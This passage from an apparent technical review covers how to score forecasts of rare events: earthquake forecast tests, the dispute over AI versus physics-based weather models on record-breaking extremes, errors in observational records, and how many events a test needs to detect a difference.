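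The rule is significant at $P<0.001$ by this common test, although it uses only the well-known fact that earthquakes cluster. Shuffling destroys the clustering, so almost any method that reacts to recent earthquakes will do better on the real catalogue than on the shuffled ones. Luen and Stark recommend comparing a new method with such a simple rule on the real catalogue. Another solution is to extend Molchan's weights to time and measure $\tau$ by the share of earthquakes expected during the alarms under ETAS. An alarm just after a large earthquake then adds a lot to $\tau$, and only a method that uses information missing from ETAS has positive skill.

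### Which score to use

| Purpose | Main score | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing forecasts of earthquake numbers | Information gain per earthquake over ETAS | The largest single contribution, and separate results for the weeks after large earthquakes |
| Comparing probabilities of a rare event when a confident miss is dangerous | Log score | Any lower limit on the probabilities |
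| Comparing probabilities when absolute errors matter most | Brier score | The score of a constant base-rate forecast |
| Comparing forecasts of temperature or rainfall in general | CRPS | Calibration |
| Comparing forecasts of extreme temperature or rainfall | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Both conditions of tail calibration |
| Judging alarms without probabilities | Molchan diagram with a clustered reference | The result of a simple rule such as Luen and Stark's |
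| Deciding whether to act on a warning | Cost of acting against losses avoided | The share of alarms that were right and the share of events missed |

Developers should choose the score before they see the results. Each of the five Italian models was the best at some range of decision thresholds, so a team that chose the score afterwards could have declared any of them the winner.

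## Whether AI weather models fail on record-breaking extremes

In April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that HRES still forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than leading AI models. Six months later, Wessel and colleagues reported that newer AI models forecast record-breaking heat better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Much of the disagreement comes from which cases each team scored and what each kind of forecast represents.

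### The test on the records of 2018 and 2020

Zhang and colleagues counted a heat record whenever a grid cell was hotter than any ERA5 value for that cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, so a warm January day can be a record. They defined cold and wind records the same way. For 2020, they checked nearly 245,000 land cells twice a day and found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. About one check in 1,100 found a heat record, but the records are far from independent because a single heatwave sets them in many neighbouring cells.

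Most of the AI models were trained on data from the same years, 1979–2017, so a record was usually a value that did not appear in the training data for that place and time of year. The team tested GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei Cloud and Fuxi from a group in Shanghai. All three are deterministic, meaning they give a single value for each place and time.

Across all weather in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. On record-breaking events alone, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and the gap was largest in the first few days. The same pattern held in 2018. HRES also had smaller errors on these events than the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather when all three were scored against the same analysis.

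The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated those that occurred. Their underestimates grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, while those of HRES grew much less. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data. They argue that a physics-based model has no such cap because its equations also hold for unprecedented weather. In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Tandon (2026) quotes team member Erich Fischer calling the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly.

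### The forecaster's dilemma

The main comparison uses only the cases in which a record occurred. It penalizes a model for missing a record but not for forecasting one that never came, so forecasting more extreme values can improve a model's score. Similarly, a forecaster whose forecasts are checked only after disasters does well by always predicting disaster. Lerch and colleagues named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015).

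Suppose the best available forecast of a town's temperature on every summer day is a normal distribution with a mean of 35 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The temperature then exceeds 39 °C on about one day in 44. The table compares three forecasters by their root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error.

| Forecaster | RMSE, all days | RMSE, days above 39 °C | Average error, days above 39 °C |
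|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts the mean, 35 °C | 2.0 | 4.8 | −4.7 |
| Always adds 4 °C to the mean | 4.5 | 1.0 | −0.7 |
| Draws a temperature at random from the distribution | 2.8 | 5.2 | −4.7 |

The forecaster who adds 4 °C cannot predict which days will be hot, yet does by far the best on the hottest days and by far the worst overall.

Selecting cases by outcome also produces underestimates that grow with the margin, even without a cap. Days above 41 °C average 41.6 °C, so a forecast of the true mean is 6.6 °C too low on those days, compared with 4.7 °C too low on days above 39 °C. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) make this objection to Zhang and colleagues' conclusion in *Beyond the record*. Real underestimates should grow more slowly than in this example, because the mean changes from day to day and a good forecast is already high before most heat records. Underestimates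 that grow faster than an ideal forecast's would be evidence of a cap, but Zhang and colleagues did not make that comparison.

### Mean forecasts and single outcomes

Wessel and colleagues object that the AI models and HRES forecast different things. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast the mean of the possible outcomes, like the forecaster who always says 35 °C. HRES is a single simulation, so it shows one possible outcome, much like the forecaster who draws at random. The mean forecaster never forecasts a day above 39 °C, while the random forecaster does so as often as such days occur, though usually on the wrong days. We should therefore expect a model trained to minimise squared error to forecast too few records, and this shortage does not show that neural networks cannot forecast extremes.

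This argument explains the shortage, but not why HRES had smaller errors on the records. In the example, the random forecaster underestimates the hot days by as much as the mean forecaster, and has a larger RMSE because its random variation adds to the error. Forecasting one possible outcome instead of the mean is therefore no advantage, even when only the hot days are scored. HRES must have forecast higher temperatures than the AI models, on average, before heat records. It may have had better information, it may exaggerate heat, or the AI models' forecasts may have been below the true mean.

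One of Wessel and colleagues' own results also supports this. HRES was above the mean of ECMWF's ensemble for more than 80% of the heat records of 2022, whereas a random member of that ensemble would have been above the mean about half the time.

### When false alarms count

For heat, exaggeration is probably part of the explanation. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with three deterministic AI models on the records of 2022. The team, which includes the lead author of the April study, started all four models from the same analysis data and scored them against the same data. The table gives their results for HRES and two of the AI models, with lead times of one to ten days combined.

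| Record | Model | Records missed | Forecast records that did not occur | Records forecast ÷ records observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Heat | GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Heat | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Cold | HRES | 49% | 46% | 0.95 |
| Cold | GraphCast | 70% | 37% | 0.48 |
| Cold | Aurora | 65% | 22% | 0.45 |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| Wind | GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
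| Wind | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

HRES forecast about 50% more heat records than occurred, which helps it in any test that ignores false alarms. It forecast about the right number of cold and wind records, so overforecasting is a less likely explanation for its lead on those.

When Biegert and colleagues scored only the observed records, HRES again did best. They then used a version of squared error that concentrates on values beyond the old record and also counts false alarms. On that score, HRES did much worse than all three AI models at longer lead times. But this score favours models that tend not to forecast records, because it penalises a false alarm more than a miss of the same size. A forecast 2 °C above the record gets a penalty of 12 if the temperature stays 2 °C below it, while a forecast 2 °C below the record gets a penalty of 4 if the temperature ends up 2 °C above it.

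Biegert and colleagues also assessed the forecasts' informativeness and calibration separately. The models' forecasts were about equally informative about records, although Pangu-Weather's were somewhat less so, and the rankings depended mostly on calibration. A health service that fears missing a heatwave might therefore prefer HRES, while a user more concerned about false alarms might prefer Aurora.

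### The checks in the original study

Zhang and colleagues knew about the forecaster's dilemma and included checks against it. In one, they raised or lowered all of a model's forecasts in steps, and at each step compared the share of records the model caught with the share of its record forecasts that were right. Raising the forecasts can compensate for a mean forecast's muted extremes, because it takes the forecast past the record more often. Yet for any given share of records caught, HRES's record forecasts were right more often than GraphCast's. The difference between means and single outcomes does not easily explain this result.

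*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (June 2026) came to the opposite conclusion for the same three AI models and the same test year. Biegert, Allen and colleagues converted each model's single-value forecasts into probabilities, based on the weather that had followed similar forecasts from that model. They scored those probabilities on all cases, including those in which no record was broken. GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time.

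That result shows only the potential of GraphCast's forecasts, because the team fitted the conversion to the same 2020 data they used for scoring. A real forecaster would have had to fit the conversion to earlier years, and it would then have given every new record a probability of zero, because the method assigns probability only to values that have already occurred. The two studies also used different grids and different data as truth, and either difference could have contributed to the conflicting results.

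In their other check, Zhang and colleagues selected cases by forecast instead of outcome, keeping those in which HRES and the operational version of GraphCast both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. Exaggerated forecasts no longer have an advantage, because a forecast record that doesn't occur counts as an error. HRES still had smaller errors than GraphCast.

This check answers the objection based on the forecaster's dilemma, but it leaves far fewer cases as evidence because GraphCast seldom forecasts a record. In all of those cases, even a mean forecast was beyond the old record. The result may also depend on the data used as truth. Van Velthoven and colleagues made a similar selection for 2020 on a coarser grid and got less consistent rankings. With ERA5 as truth, the AI models did better than HRES on the wind records that both had forecast.

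### Ensembles against ensembles

Comparing ensembles avoids the mismatch between means and single outcomes, because each ensemble gives probabilities. Wessel and colleagues tested two AI ensembles from Google DeepMind, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast), on heat over land in 2022. They again defined records relative to 1979–2017, but scored every case, whether or not it broke a record.

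Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had a 24% better Brier score for heat records than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. The AI ensembles also did better at every other lead time, from 12 hours to five days. In London on 19 July 2022, during a European heatwave, the temperature was higher than any member of the physics-based ensemble had forecast either 36 or 12 hours earlier. The AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen, gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value. They were less accurate in Brussels, where they at first forecast temperatures that were too high.

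Weather services usually correct an ensemble statistically before using it, so the uncorrected ensemble is a fairly weak baseline. WeatherNext 2's advantage shrinks to about 12% when it is compared with the ensemble after the standard correction.

Wessel and colleagues also report that, depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the heat records were above every member of the uncorrected physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. Anyone relying on that physics-based ensemble would have had no warning of those records. But this figure counts only cases where a record occurred, so it has the same flaw as the comparison Wessel and colleagues criticise. An ensemble can lower its share of misses just by forecasting more extreme heat. The corrected physics-based ensemble, which forecasts too many records, did as well as WeatherNext 2, at 9–16%. WeatherNext 2 also has 64 members to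 the physics-based ensemble's 50, which gives it more chances to include an extreme value. The Brier score is better evidence because it penalises false alarms and the team adjusted it for ensemble size.

The test is weaker evidence about extrapolation than the word "record" suggests. Records were defined against 1979–2017, but according to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of WeatherNext 2 behind the public archive of 2022 forecasts was trained on weather data up to 2021. Some of the record values may therefore have been within the range of its training data. Wessel and colleagues conclude that any limits on extrapolation do not currently make the AI ensembles worse than the physics-based one at forecasting record heat, but they do not claim to have ruled out such limits.

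### Cold, wind and larger margins

Wessel and colleagues tested only heat, but Van Velthoven and colleagues also tested cold and wind. They compared four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, with the physics-based ensemble over land in 2022, and defined a record as a value more extreme than any in ERA5 from 1979 to 2021. They used a threshold-weighted CRPS with the old record as the threshold, so false alarms worsened a model's score.

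Two days ahead, all four AI ensembles scored better than the physics-based one, by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. Ten days ahead, their advantage shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind, three of the AI ensembles were 16–19% better at two days, but GenCast-mini, a smaller version of GenCast, was 29% worse.

The team then raised the threshold to see whether the AI ensembles failed at values further beyond the old record. They measured the margin in units of the local year-to-year standard deviation of each month's most extreme value. At two standard deviations beyond the heat record, the AI ensembles' advantage two days ahead grew to 55–62%, whereas a soft cap would be expected to shrink it.

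This is weaker evidence against a cap than it seems. Only 28 cases in the year were that far beyond the heat record, and several may belong to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble forecast such extremes about eight times as often as they occurred, so most of the AI ensembles' advantage came from raising fewer false alarms. In those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. Scoring only the cases where extreme heat occurred favours an ensemble that forecasts extremes too often, but the result means that nobody has yet shown an AI advantage on the most extreme heat that occurred.

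The evidence for cold is better. On the 203 cases two units beyond the cold record, WeatherNext 2's average threshold-weighted CRPS was about half that of the physics-based ensemble (0.38 against 0.74). It scored better when the extreme cold occurred but received slightly larger penalties when that cold did not occur. For wind at the same margin beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 and one other AI ensemble scored about 5% worse than the physics-based ensemble ten days ahead.

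The two October studies disagree about the physics-based ensemble's main fault. Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast too few heat records, whereas Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast far too many records broken by large margins. The studies used different thresholds and different data as truth, which can also change how the AI models rank.

In all of these studies, the deterministic AI models forecast too few records, so forecasters should not rely on their single values alone to judge whether a record will fall. There is good evidence that the newer AI ensembles gave better probabilities than ECMWF's ensemble for heat and cold records over land in 2022. But the main ensemble results all come from that year, and ECMWF has since increased its ensemble's resolution. It is not yet clear whether the AI ensembles would still do better in other years or against the current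 system.

### Tropical cyclones

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested AI ensembles on tropical cyclones that reached hurricane strength. They turned each ensemble's predicted storm positions into a map of probability density and scored the density at the storm's actual position. WeatherNext 2 outscored the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. It also placed the areas of strongest wind more accurately.

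WeatherNext 2 and GenCast both underestimated peak cyclone winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the analysis on average. Limited extrapolation is one possible cause. Another is that the models learned to produce weak storms from training data in which the storms are too weak. ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds, and the wind speeds in the AI forecasts remained close to ERA5's even though the developers had fine-tuned the models on an analysis with stronger winds.

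This test has its own selection problem. Chalumeau and colleagues chose storms that had occurred, so the test did not penalize models for forecasting cyclones that never formed. They also point out that another benchmark, TCBench, found an American physics-based ensemble better at forecasting storm tracks than the AI ensembles it tested, though TCBench used different models, seasons and scores from theirs.

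### Testing extrapolation directly

A model trained on weather from the whole world may have seen conditions elsewhere that would set a local record. A temperature that London has never had may be ordinary in Madrid, and the model may be able to apply what it has learned about one place to another. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, perhaps because similar weather had occurred in other regions. The record tests above cannot distinguish such transfer between regions from true extrapolation, because they define a record by the history of a single grid cell.

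A direct test has to control which events are in the model's training data. For *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed the strongest tropical cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI model, and retrained it. This made those storms gray swans, meaning events that are physically possible but absent from the training data. Zhang and colleagues report that FourCastNet forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included such storms.

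This is better evidence of an extrapolation problem than the comparisons with HRES. The two versions are the same kind of model trained on different data, so the distinction between mean forecasts and single outcomes cannot explain the gap between them. But FourCastNet is an older, deterministic model, and its weakness on strong cyclones may not extend to heat or to newer ensembles. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with a model such as WeatherNext 2, leaving the most extreme heatwaves as well as the strongest storms out of the training data.

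## When the observations used as truth are incomplete, disputed or late

Most of the tests on record heat scored forecasts against an analysis, which is partly the product of a weather model. Earthquake tests use a catalogue, in which every location and magnitude is an estimate. Errors in these records change the models' scores, and for rare events they can change which model scores best.

### Two datasets, two sets of heat records

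Wessel and colleagues scored their main forecasts for 2022 against ECMWF's operational analysis, the starting state of its HRES forecasts, and then repeated the scoring with ERA5 as the truth. In both cases, ERA5's values for 1979–2017 set the record to beat. ERA5 had 622,799 records in 2022 and the operational analysis had 795,818. Only 317,268 were in both, which is about half of ERA5's records and 40% of the operational analysis's. The datasets agree better on milder heat. When ERA5 was above its 90th percentile, the operational analysis also exceeded that threshold in 65% of cases.

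Some of the mismatches are near misses, with a record on a similar day or in a nearby cell. Others come from systematic differences. The operational analysis has a resolution of about 9 km and ERA5 about 31 km, so they represent mountains and coasts differently, and the operational analysis has many more records there. If the operational analysis is always 2 °C warmer than ERA5 in a certain valley, a day that is 1 °C below the old record in ERA5 counts as a record in the operational analysis, although nothing unusual happened.

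The choice of dataset also changes the ranking. The AI ensembles WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen clearly beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at every threshold when scored against the operational analysis. Against ERA5, they had better Brier scores than the physics-based ensemble for records 84 hours ahead, when it is day over most of the world's land, but worse scores 72 hours ahead, when it is mostly night. They had given high probabilities to many records that appear only in the operational analysis, and those forecasts count as false alarms against ERA5.

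Models tend to score best against the dataset they were trained on. Google DeepMind had fine-tuned both of these ensembles on the operational analysis. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 showed the opposite pattern in 2020. It was the worst of all the models against the operational analysis but clearly beat the physics-based ensemble against ERA5. The same happens with a simple statistical correction of the physics-based ensemble. When Wessel and colleagues fitted the correction to ERA5, the corrected ensemble beat both operational AI ensembles on overall temperature forecasts scored against ERA5. When they fitted it to the operational analysis instead, the corrected ensemble did no better against ERA5 than the uncorrected one.

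Researchers often score each model against the dataset it was trained on, to avoid penalising it for differences between datasets. But this also rewards a model for learning its dataset's errors. Wessel and colleagues consider the operational analysis more reliable because it has a finer grid, a newer physical model and more observations. Those reasons are reasonable, but they don't show how much of the AI ensembles' lead comes from having been tuned to that analysis.

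### Checking against weather stations

Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against temperature readings from 5,778 weather stations, which were outside both datasets. For each station, they used the forecast from the nearest land grid cell and defined records by the station's readings from 1979–2017. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% better at the same lead times.

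The station readings are the best evidence that the AI ensembles' lead is real, because the developers did not train the ensembles directly on them. But the lead at 72 hours is less than half as large against the station readings as against the operational analysis. About half of the station records were also above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 9–21% of the records in the operational analysis. One likely reason for these extra misses is that a forecast describes a grid cell up to 28 km wide, while a thermometer measures a single spot that may be lower or more sheltered than the rest of the cell.

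The stations are not a fully independent check, since both ERA5 and the operational analysis use their readings. They are also sparse in much of Africa, where many of the records appear in different places in the two datasets.

### A score that allows for errors in the record

If we know how often the data are wrong, we can correct the score. Let $r_0$ be the probability that the data show an event that did not happen, and $r_1$ the probability that they miss one that did. For a forecast probability $p$ and a recorded outcome $y$ (1 for an event, 0 for none), the statistician Christopher Ferro's corrected Brier score is

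$$(p-y)^2+\frac{r_y\,(2p-1)(1-2y)}{1-r_0-r_1}$$

where $r_y$ is $r_1$ if the data show an event and $r_0$ if they don't. Suppose the data miss half of all real events and never invent one. A forecast of 30% for an event that really happened should score $0.7^2 = 0.49$. The corrected score is 0.89 when the data show the event and 0.09 when they miss it. Neither is right, but they average 0.49.

The formula assumes that errors in the data are independent of the forecast. This is false for a model that has learned one dataset's errors, so Wessel and colleagues used a later version with separate error rates for ten ranges of forecast probability. That version gives the right score on average but is no longer proper. It also becomes unreliable when $1-r_0-r_1$ falls below about 0.05, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

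Nobody knows the true error rates, so Wessel and colleagues treated one dataset as the truth and the other as a flawed record of it, and then swapped them. The AI ensembles had better corrected scores both ways. This supports their conclusion less strongly than they believe, and less strongly than the station test does. If the error rates were exact for every forecast probability, the corrected score against one dataset would equal the ordinary score against the other. With ERA5 as the assumed truth, the corrected score should therefore have put the physics-based ensemble ahead for records at 72 hours, as the ordinary score against ERA5 did. It did not, probably because the error rates were estimated over wide ranges of forecast probability. Most forecasts for a record fall in the lowest range, 0–10%, where a forecast of 1% is treated like one of 9%.

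### What an earthquake catalogue leaves out

Seismologists compile earthquake catalogues with programs that detect seismic waves in each station's recording, group the arrivals from each earthquake, and calculate its location and magnitude. Stockman and colleagues explain that even simple programs need at least four arrivals at different stations within a short time, so small or remote earthquakes can go unrecorded. A catalogue's magnitude of completeness is the magnitude above which it records nearly every earthquake. In southern California, it fell from 3.25 to 1.8 as the network improved.

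Seismologists usually estimate completeness from the Gutenberg–Richter law. With $b=1$, a region with 100 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more should have about 1,000 of magnitude 2 or more. If the catalogue lists only 600, it is probably incomplete at magnitude 2. This method assumes that the law holds for small earthquakes, and seismologists can't confirm that from an incomplete catalogue.

Differences in catalogue completeness can look like differences in earthquake activity. *Towards a harmonized operational earthquake forecasting model for Europe* (Han, Mizrahi and Wiemer, 2025) reports that the magnitude above which the catalogue is complete still differed by up to 1.5 units between European regions in the 1990s. With $b=1$, one region could then record about thirty times as many earthquakes as another that is equally active. A model scored on the raw catalogue would get credit for learning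 where small earthquakes are better detected.

Gaps are worst just after a large earthquake, when the waves of many aftershocks overlap and the larger ones hide the smaller. Stockman and colleagues use this formula for the magnitude of completeness at time $t$ after a mainshock of magnitude $M$:

$$M_c = \frac{M}{2} - 0.25 - \log_{10} t$$

Each tenfold increase in time since the mainshock lowers $M_c$ by one unit. With $b=1$, this raises the share of aftershocks that the network records tenfold, while the true rate falls tenfold by Omori's law with $p=1$. The two effects cancel, so the catalogue shows a steady rate of small aftershocks while the true rate falls steeply. A model that learns this steady rate will score well on the same catalogue but will be wrong about the true rate.

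Missing data affect some models more than others. Stockman and colleagues simulated a catalogue with ETAS and used a formula to remove the aftershocks that a seismic network would have missed, about 2% of the training earthquakes and 1% of the test earthquakes. ETAS and one neural model, AutoSTPP, then scored worse on timing, while DeepSTPP and NSTPP did about as well as before. Zhu attributes the gains of neural point processes over ETAS mainly to better handling of such gaps. Zhu's own QuakeGen was trained on raw global catalogues, so it learned to forecast what seismic networks would record. To test whether a neural model has learned anything more about earthquakes, researchers could score only events above the magnitude of completeness at the time of each event, or compare the model with a version of ETAS that accounts for the gaps, which Zhu notes already exists.

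### Catalogues change after the event

Early magnitude estimates can be far off. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported on 24 October that the German research centre GFZ had revised the magnitude of an earthquake in Vanuatu from 6.5 to 7.1. In the USGS aftershock formula with $b=1$, that revision raises the expected number of aftershocks fourfold, so a forecast based on the first figure would have been much too low even with a perfect model.

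The number of recorded earthquakes changes too. *Testing the effect of deficient real-time earthquake catalogs* (Christophersen, Rhoades and colleagues, 2016) compares early and final records of the magnitude 7.1 Darfield earthquake, which struck New Zealand's Canterbury region in 2010. The initial catalogue listed six earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more in the first 24 hours. The final one, which took more than 18 months to complete, listed 20. A forecast of 18 such earthquakes would have looked three times too high against the initial catalogue but nearly right against the final one.

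It therefore makes sense to score forecasts against the final catalogue, but using that catalogue as the model's input is a form of leakage, because a forecaster would have had only the early version. In *The forecasting skill of physics-based seismicity models*, Cattania, Werner and colleagues (2018) tested how much this matters for the same New Zealand sequence. They gave the models either preliminary data or the best data available later, and scored them all against the best available catalogue, which contained 394 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. Most models did better with the later data, though for a few the difference was within the margin of error.

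The later data also produced a gain that a forecaster could not have had in real time. Two versions of ETAS that used information about how the fault had slipped beat plain ETAS when they had the best data. In the simulated real-time test, they did no better than plain ETAS. The slip information arrived only on day ten, and the first ten days largely determined the score.

A better catalogue does not always improve forecasts. *On the Use of High-Resolution and Deep-Learning Seismic Catalogs* (Mancini, 2022) reports a test on the 2016–2017 earthquakes in central Italy, using catalogues complete down to magnitudes at least two units lower than the real-time catalogue. Using them did not significantly improve forecasts of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or above. This may be because the extra earthquakes were mostly small. New Zealand's early catalogue, by contrast, lacked most of the first day's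 magnitude 5 earthquakes, each of which triggers far more aftershocks than a small one.

A fair test on past data therefore gives the model a copy of the catalogue saved when each forecast would have been issued, and scores the forecasts against a later version. The two catalogues may differ in how they were compiled as well as in their errors. Han and colleagues trained their European models on a catalogue that ends in 2015 and tested them on a continuation that was compiled differently and is complete only above magnitude 4.6. They point out that a prospective test would probably face similar differences.

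### Substitutes for outcomes that take decades

Researchers who don't want to wait decades to check a forecast such as California's 30-year one have to test the model on something else.

Testing forecasts on smaller earthquakes gives results much sooner, because with $b=1$ there are about 560 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more for every one of magnitude 6.7 or more. Such a test assumes that large earthquakes occur in the same places as small ones and in a fixed proportion to them. The first assumption has some support. Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, report that a smoothed map of past earthquakes was the most informative of the models with constant rates in a five-year test. But the assumption failed in Canterbury, where one of the physics-based models that Cattania and colleagues tested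 did worse with a map of past earthquakes than with a uniform background rate, because the area had been fairly quiet before the Darfield earthquake.

The proportion of large earthquakes to small ones is also uncertain. Han and colleagues used two methods on the same European catalogue and obtained $b$ values of 0.99 and 1.23. For the same number of magnitude 4.6 earthquakes, the two values give expected numbers of magnitude 7 earthquakes that differ by a factor of nearly four. Small earthquakes also can't show whether a forecast correctly describes how the risk on a fault changes with the time since its last large rupture.

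Pooling forecasts for many faults allows an earlier test, but it mainly tests the average probability. Suppose a forecast gives each of 100 faults a 20% probability of a large earthquake in 30 years. If the rates are constant, we would expect about seven such earthquakes in the first ten years, so we could test the forecast 20 years early. But if half of the faults really had a probability of 5% and the other half 35%, the forecast would be badly wrong for every fault, and we would still expect about eight earthquakes, too close to seven for us to detect the error from the total.

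Pooling data to fit a model requires a stronger assumption, that earthquakes behave alike in all the regions. This assumption can reduce performance, since Han and colleagues found that ETAS models fitted to Europe outperformed one fitted to global data. They also suggest no longer assuming a single $b$ value for all of Europe, as they did in their own work.

Researchers can test a forecast against long historical records instead of waiting for new earthquakes. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) did this with two Italian catalogues, and *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California* (2009) used a catalogue starting in 1932 for part of its analysis. Such tests assume that long-run earthquake rates have not changed and that old and new magnitudes are comparable. But catalogues of consistent quality generally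 cover only 30 to 50 years, according to *testing aftershock models on a time scale of decades*, a project summary from New Zealand.

Han and colleagues warn that European records from before seismometers may lack even large earthquakes, and that the magnitudes they list can be wrong by more than 0.5. Magnitude errors inflate the number of earthquakes above any given magnitude, because small earthquakes are more common than large ones, so more of them are wrongly moved above that magnitude than below it. With $b=1$ and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, this number appears almost twice as high as it really is.

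Trenches across a fault can extend its earthquake record by a thousand years or more. The ten ruptures at Frazier Mountain between 800 CE and 1857 fall in at most ten of the 35 successive 30-year periods, or 29%. That share is a rough check on the site's base rate if the trenches reveal every rupture and the rate has stayed the same. Two ruptures a few years apart can look like one in the soil, which would make the estimated rate too low. Forecasters also use trench records to set the rates in their models. Testing such a model against the same trenches is circular, so good agreement is little evidence that its forecast for the next 30 years is right.

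## How many events are needed to show a difference

A new model can beat the baseline by luck, even when the record of events is perfect and the score is well chosen. Luck can produce a larger lead when there are fewer events. A power calculation shows how many events a test needs to be likely to detect a gain of a given size.

### The smallest gain a test can detect

When two models forecast the same $n$ earthquakes, each earthquake contributes a difference in log-likelihood, and the average difference is the measured information gain. If the differences are independent and have standard deviation $s$, the standard error of the average is $s/\sqrt{n}$.

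If the models are equally good, the measured gain falls within 1.96 standard errors of zero 95% of the time. A test at the 5% level therefore reports a difference only when the gain is larger than that. A true gain of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass only half the time, because the measured gain is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. To pass 80% of the time, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher. The smallest gain that the test can reliably detect is therefore

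$$g_{\min} = (1.96+0.84)\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The table assumes $s=1$. The last column shows how much higher the new model's rate for a typical earthquake must be than the other model's, if both forecast the same total number of earthquakes.

| Independent earthquakes | Smallest detectable gain | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| 196 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
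| 784 | 0.10 | 1.1 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of earthquakes needed. The first row matches one period of the Californian test, which had seven earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more. With so few events, $s$ is uncertain, and allowing for this with Student's t-distribution raises the smallest detectable gain in that row to about 1.3, or a ratio of 3.6.

A standard deviation $s$ of 1 is realistic for two fairly different models. Brehmer and colleagues' results for Italy imply about 0.95 for the two ETAS models in their test, and 0.43 for the closely related LM and LRWA. FERN+, the neural network tested in Japan, gained about 0.1 bits per earthquake over ETAS, or 0.07 in the units used here. Confirming a gain of that size would take about 1,600 independent earthquakes if $s$ is 1, or about 300 if it is 0.43.

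A small test also exaggerates the gains it detects. With seven earthquakes and a true gain of 0.2, the measured gain has to exceed 0.74 to be significant. This happens only about 8% of the time, and the published figure is then at least 3.7 times the true gain.

A small test that finds no difference is weak evidence that none exists. After the 2011 Tohoku earthquake, researchers tested whether the world's large earthquakes cluster in time or occur independently. *Power of earthquake cluster detection tests* (Dimer de Oliveira, 2012) applied such tests to a simulated process with clustering built in, and concluded that large earthquakes are too rare and catalogues too short for the tests to settle the question.

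### Why clustered events count for less

Aftershocks in one sequence are not independent evidence. If a model puts the risk on the wrong side of a fault, it will do badly on most of the aftershocks there. When each sequence has $m$ earthquakes and the contributions within a sequence have a correlation of $\rho$, $n$ earthquakes provide only as much evidence as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

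independent ones. For 200 earthquakes in ten sequences of 20, with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 19. The smallest detectable gain rises from 0.20 to 0.64.

Weather forecasts have a similar problem because one day's weather resembles the next. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025), a paper on AI weather models, uses

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,\frac{1-r_1}{1+r_1}$$

where $r_1$ is the correlation between successive score differences. If it is 0.8, a year of daily forecasts is worth about 41 independent ones. The formula works best when the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further day.

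The Diebold–Mariano test, which two economists published in 1995, includes the dependence in the standard error. If $\bar d$ is the average score difference over $T$ days, the test calculates

$$z=\frac{\sqrt{T}\,\bar d}{\hat\sigma},\qquad \hat\sigma^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{l=1}^{L}\hat\gamma_l$$

Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the daily differences and $\hat\gamma_l$ is their covariance with the differences $l$ days earlier. If good days for a model tend to follow one another, the covariances are positive, $\hat\sigma$ grows and $z$ shrinks. Brehmer and colleagues had 5,514 daily forecasts, each covering seven days, so they set $L$ to 6 to account for the overlap.

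Brehmer and colleagues compared the Diebold–Mariano test with the T-test that CSEP uses, which treats every earthquake as independent and ignores the variation in periods without earthquakes. They simulated two artificial forecasters that swapped two real models' forecasts at random each day, so that neither could be better in the long run. A test at the 10% level should then find a difference in 10% of the simulations. The T-test found one in 46.5% of them, and in 53% when they used only forecasts issued on Mondays, which do not overlap. The Diebold–Mariano test found one in about 10%.

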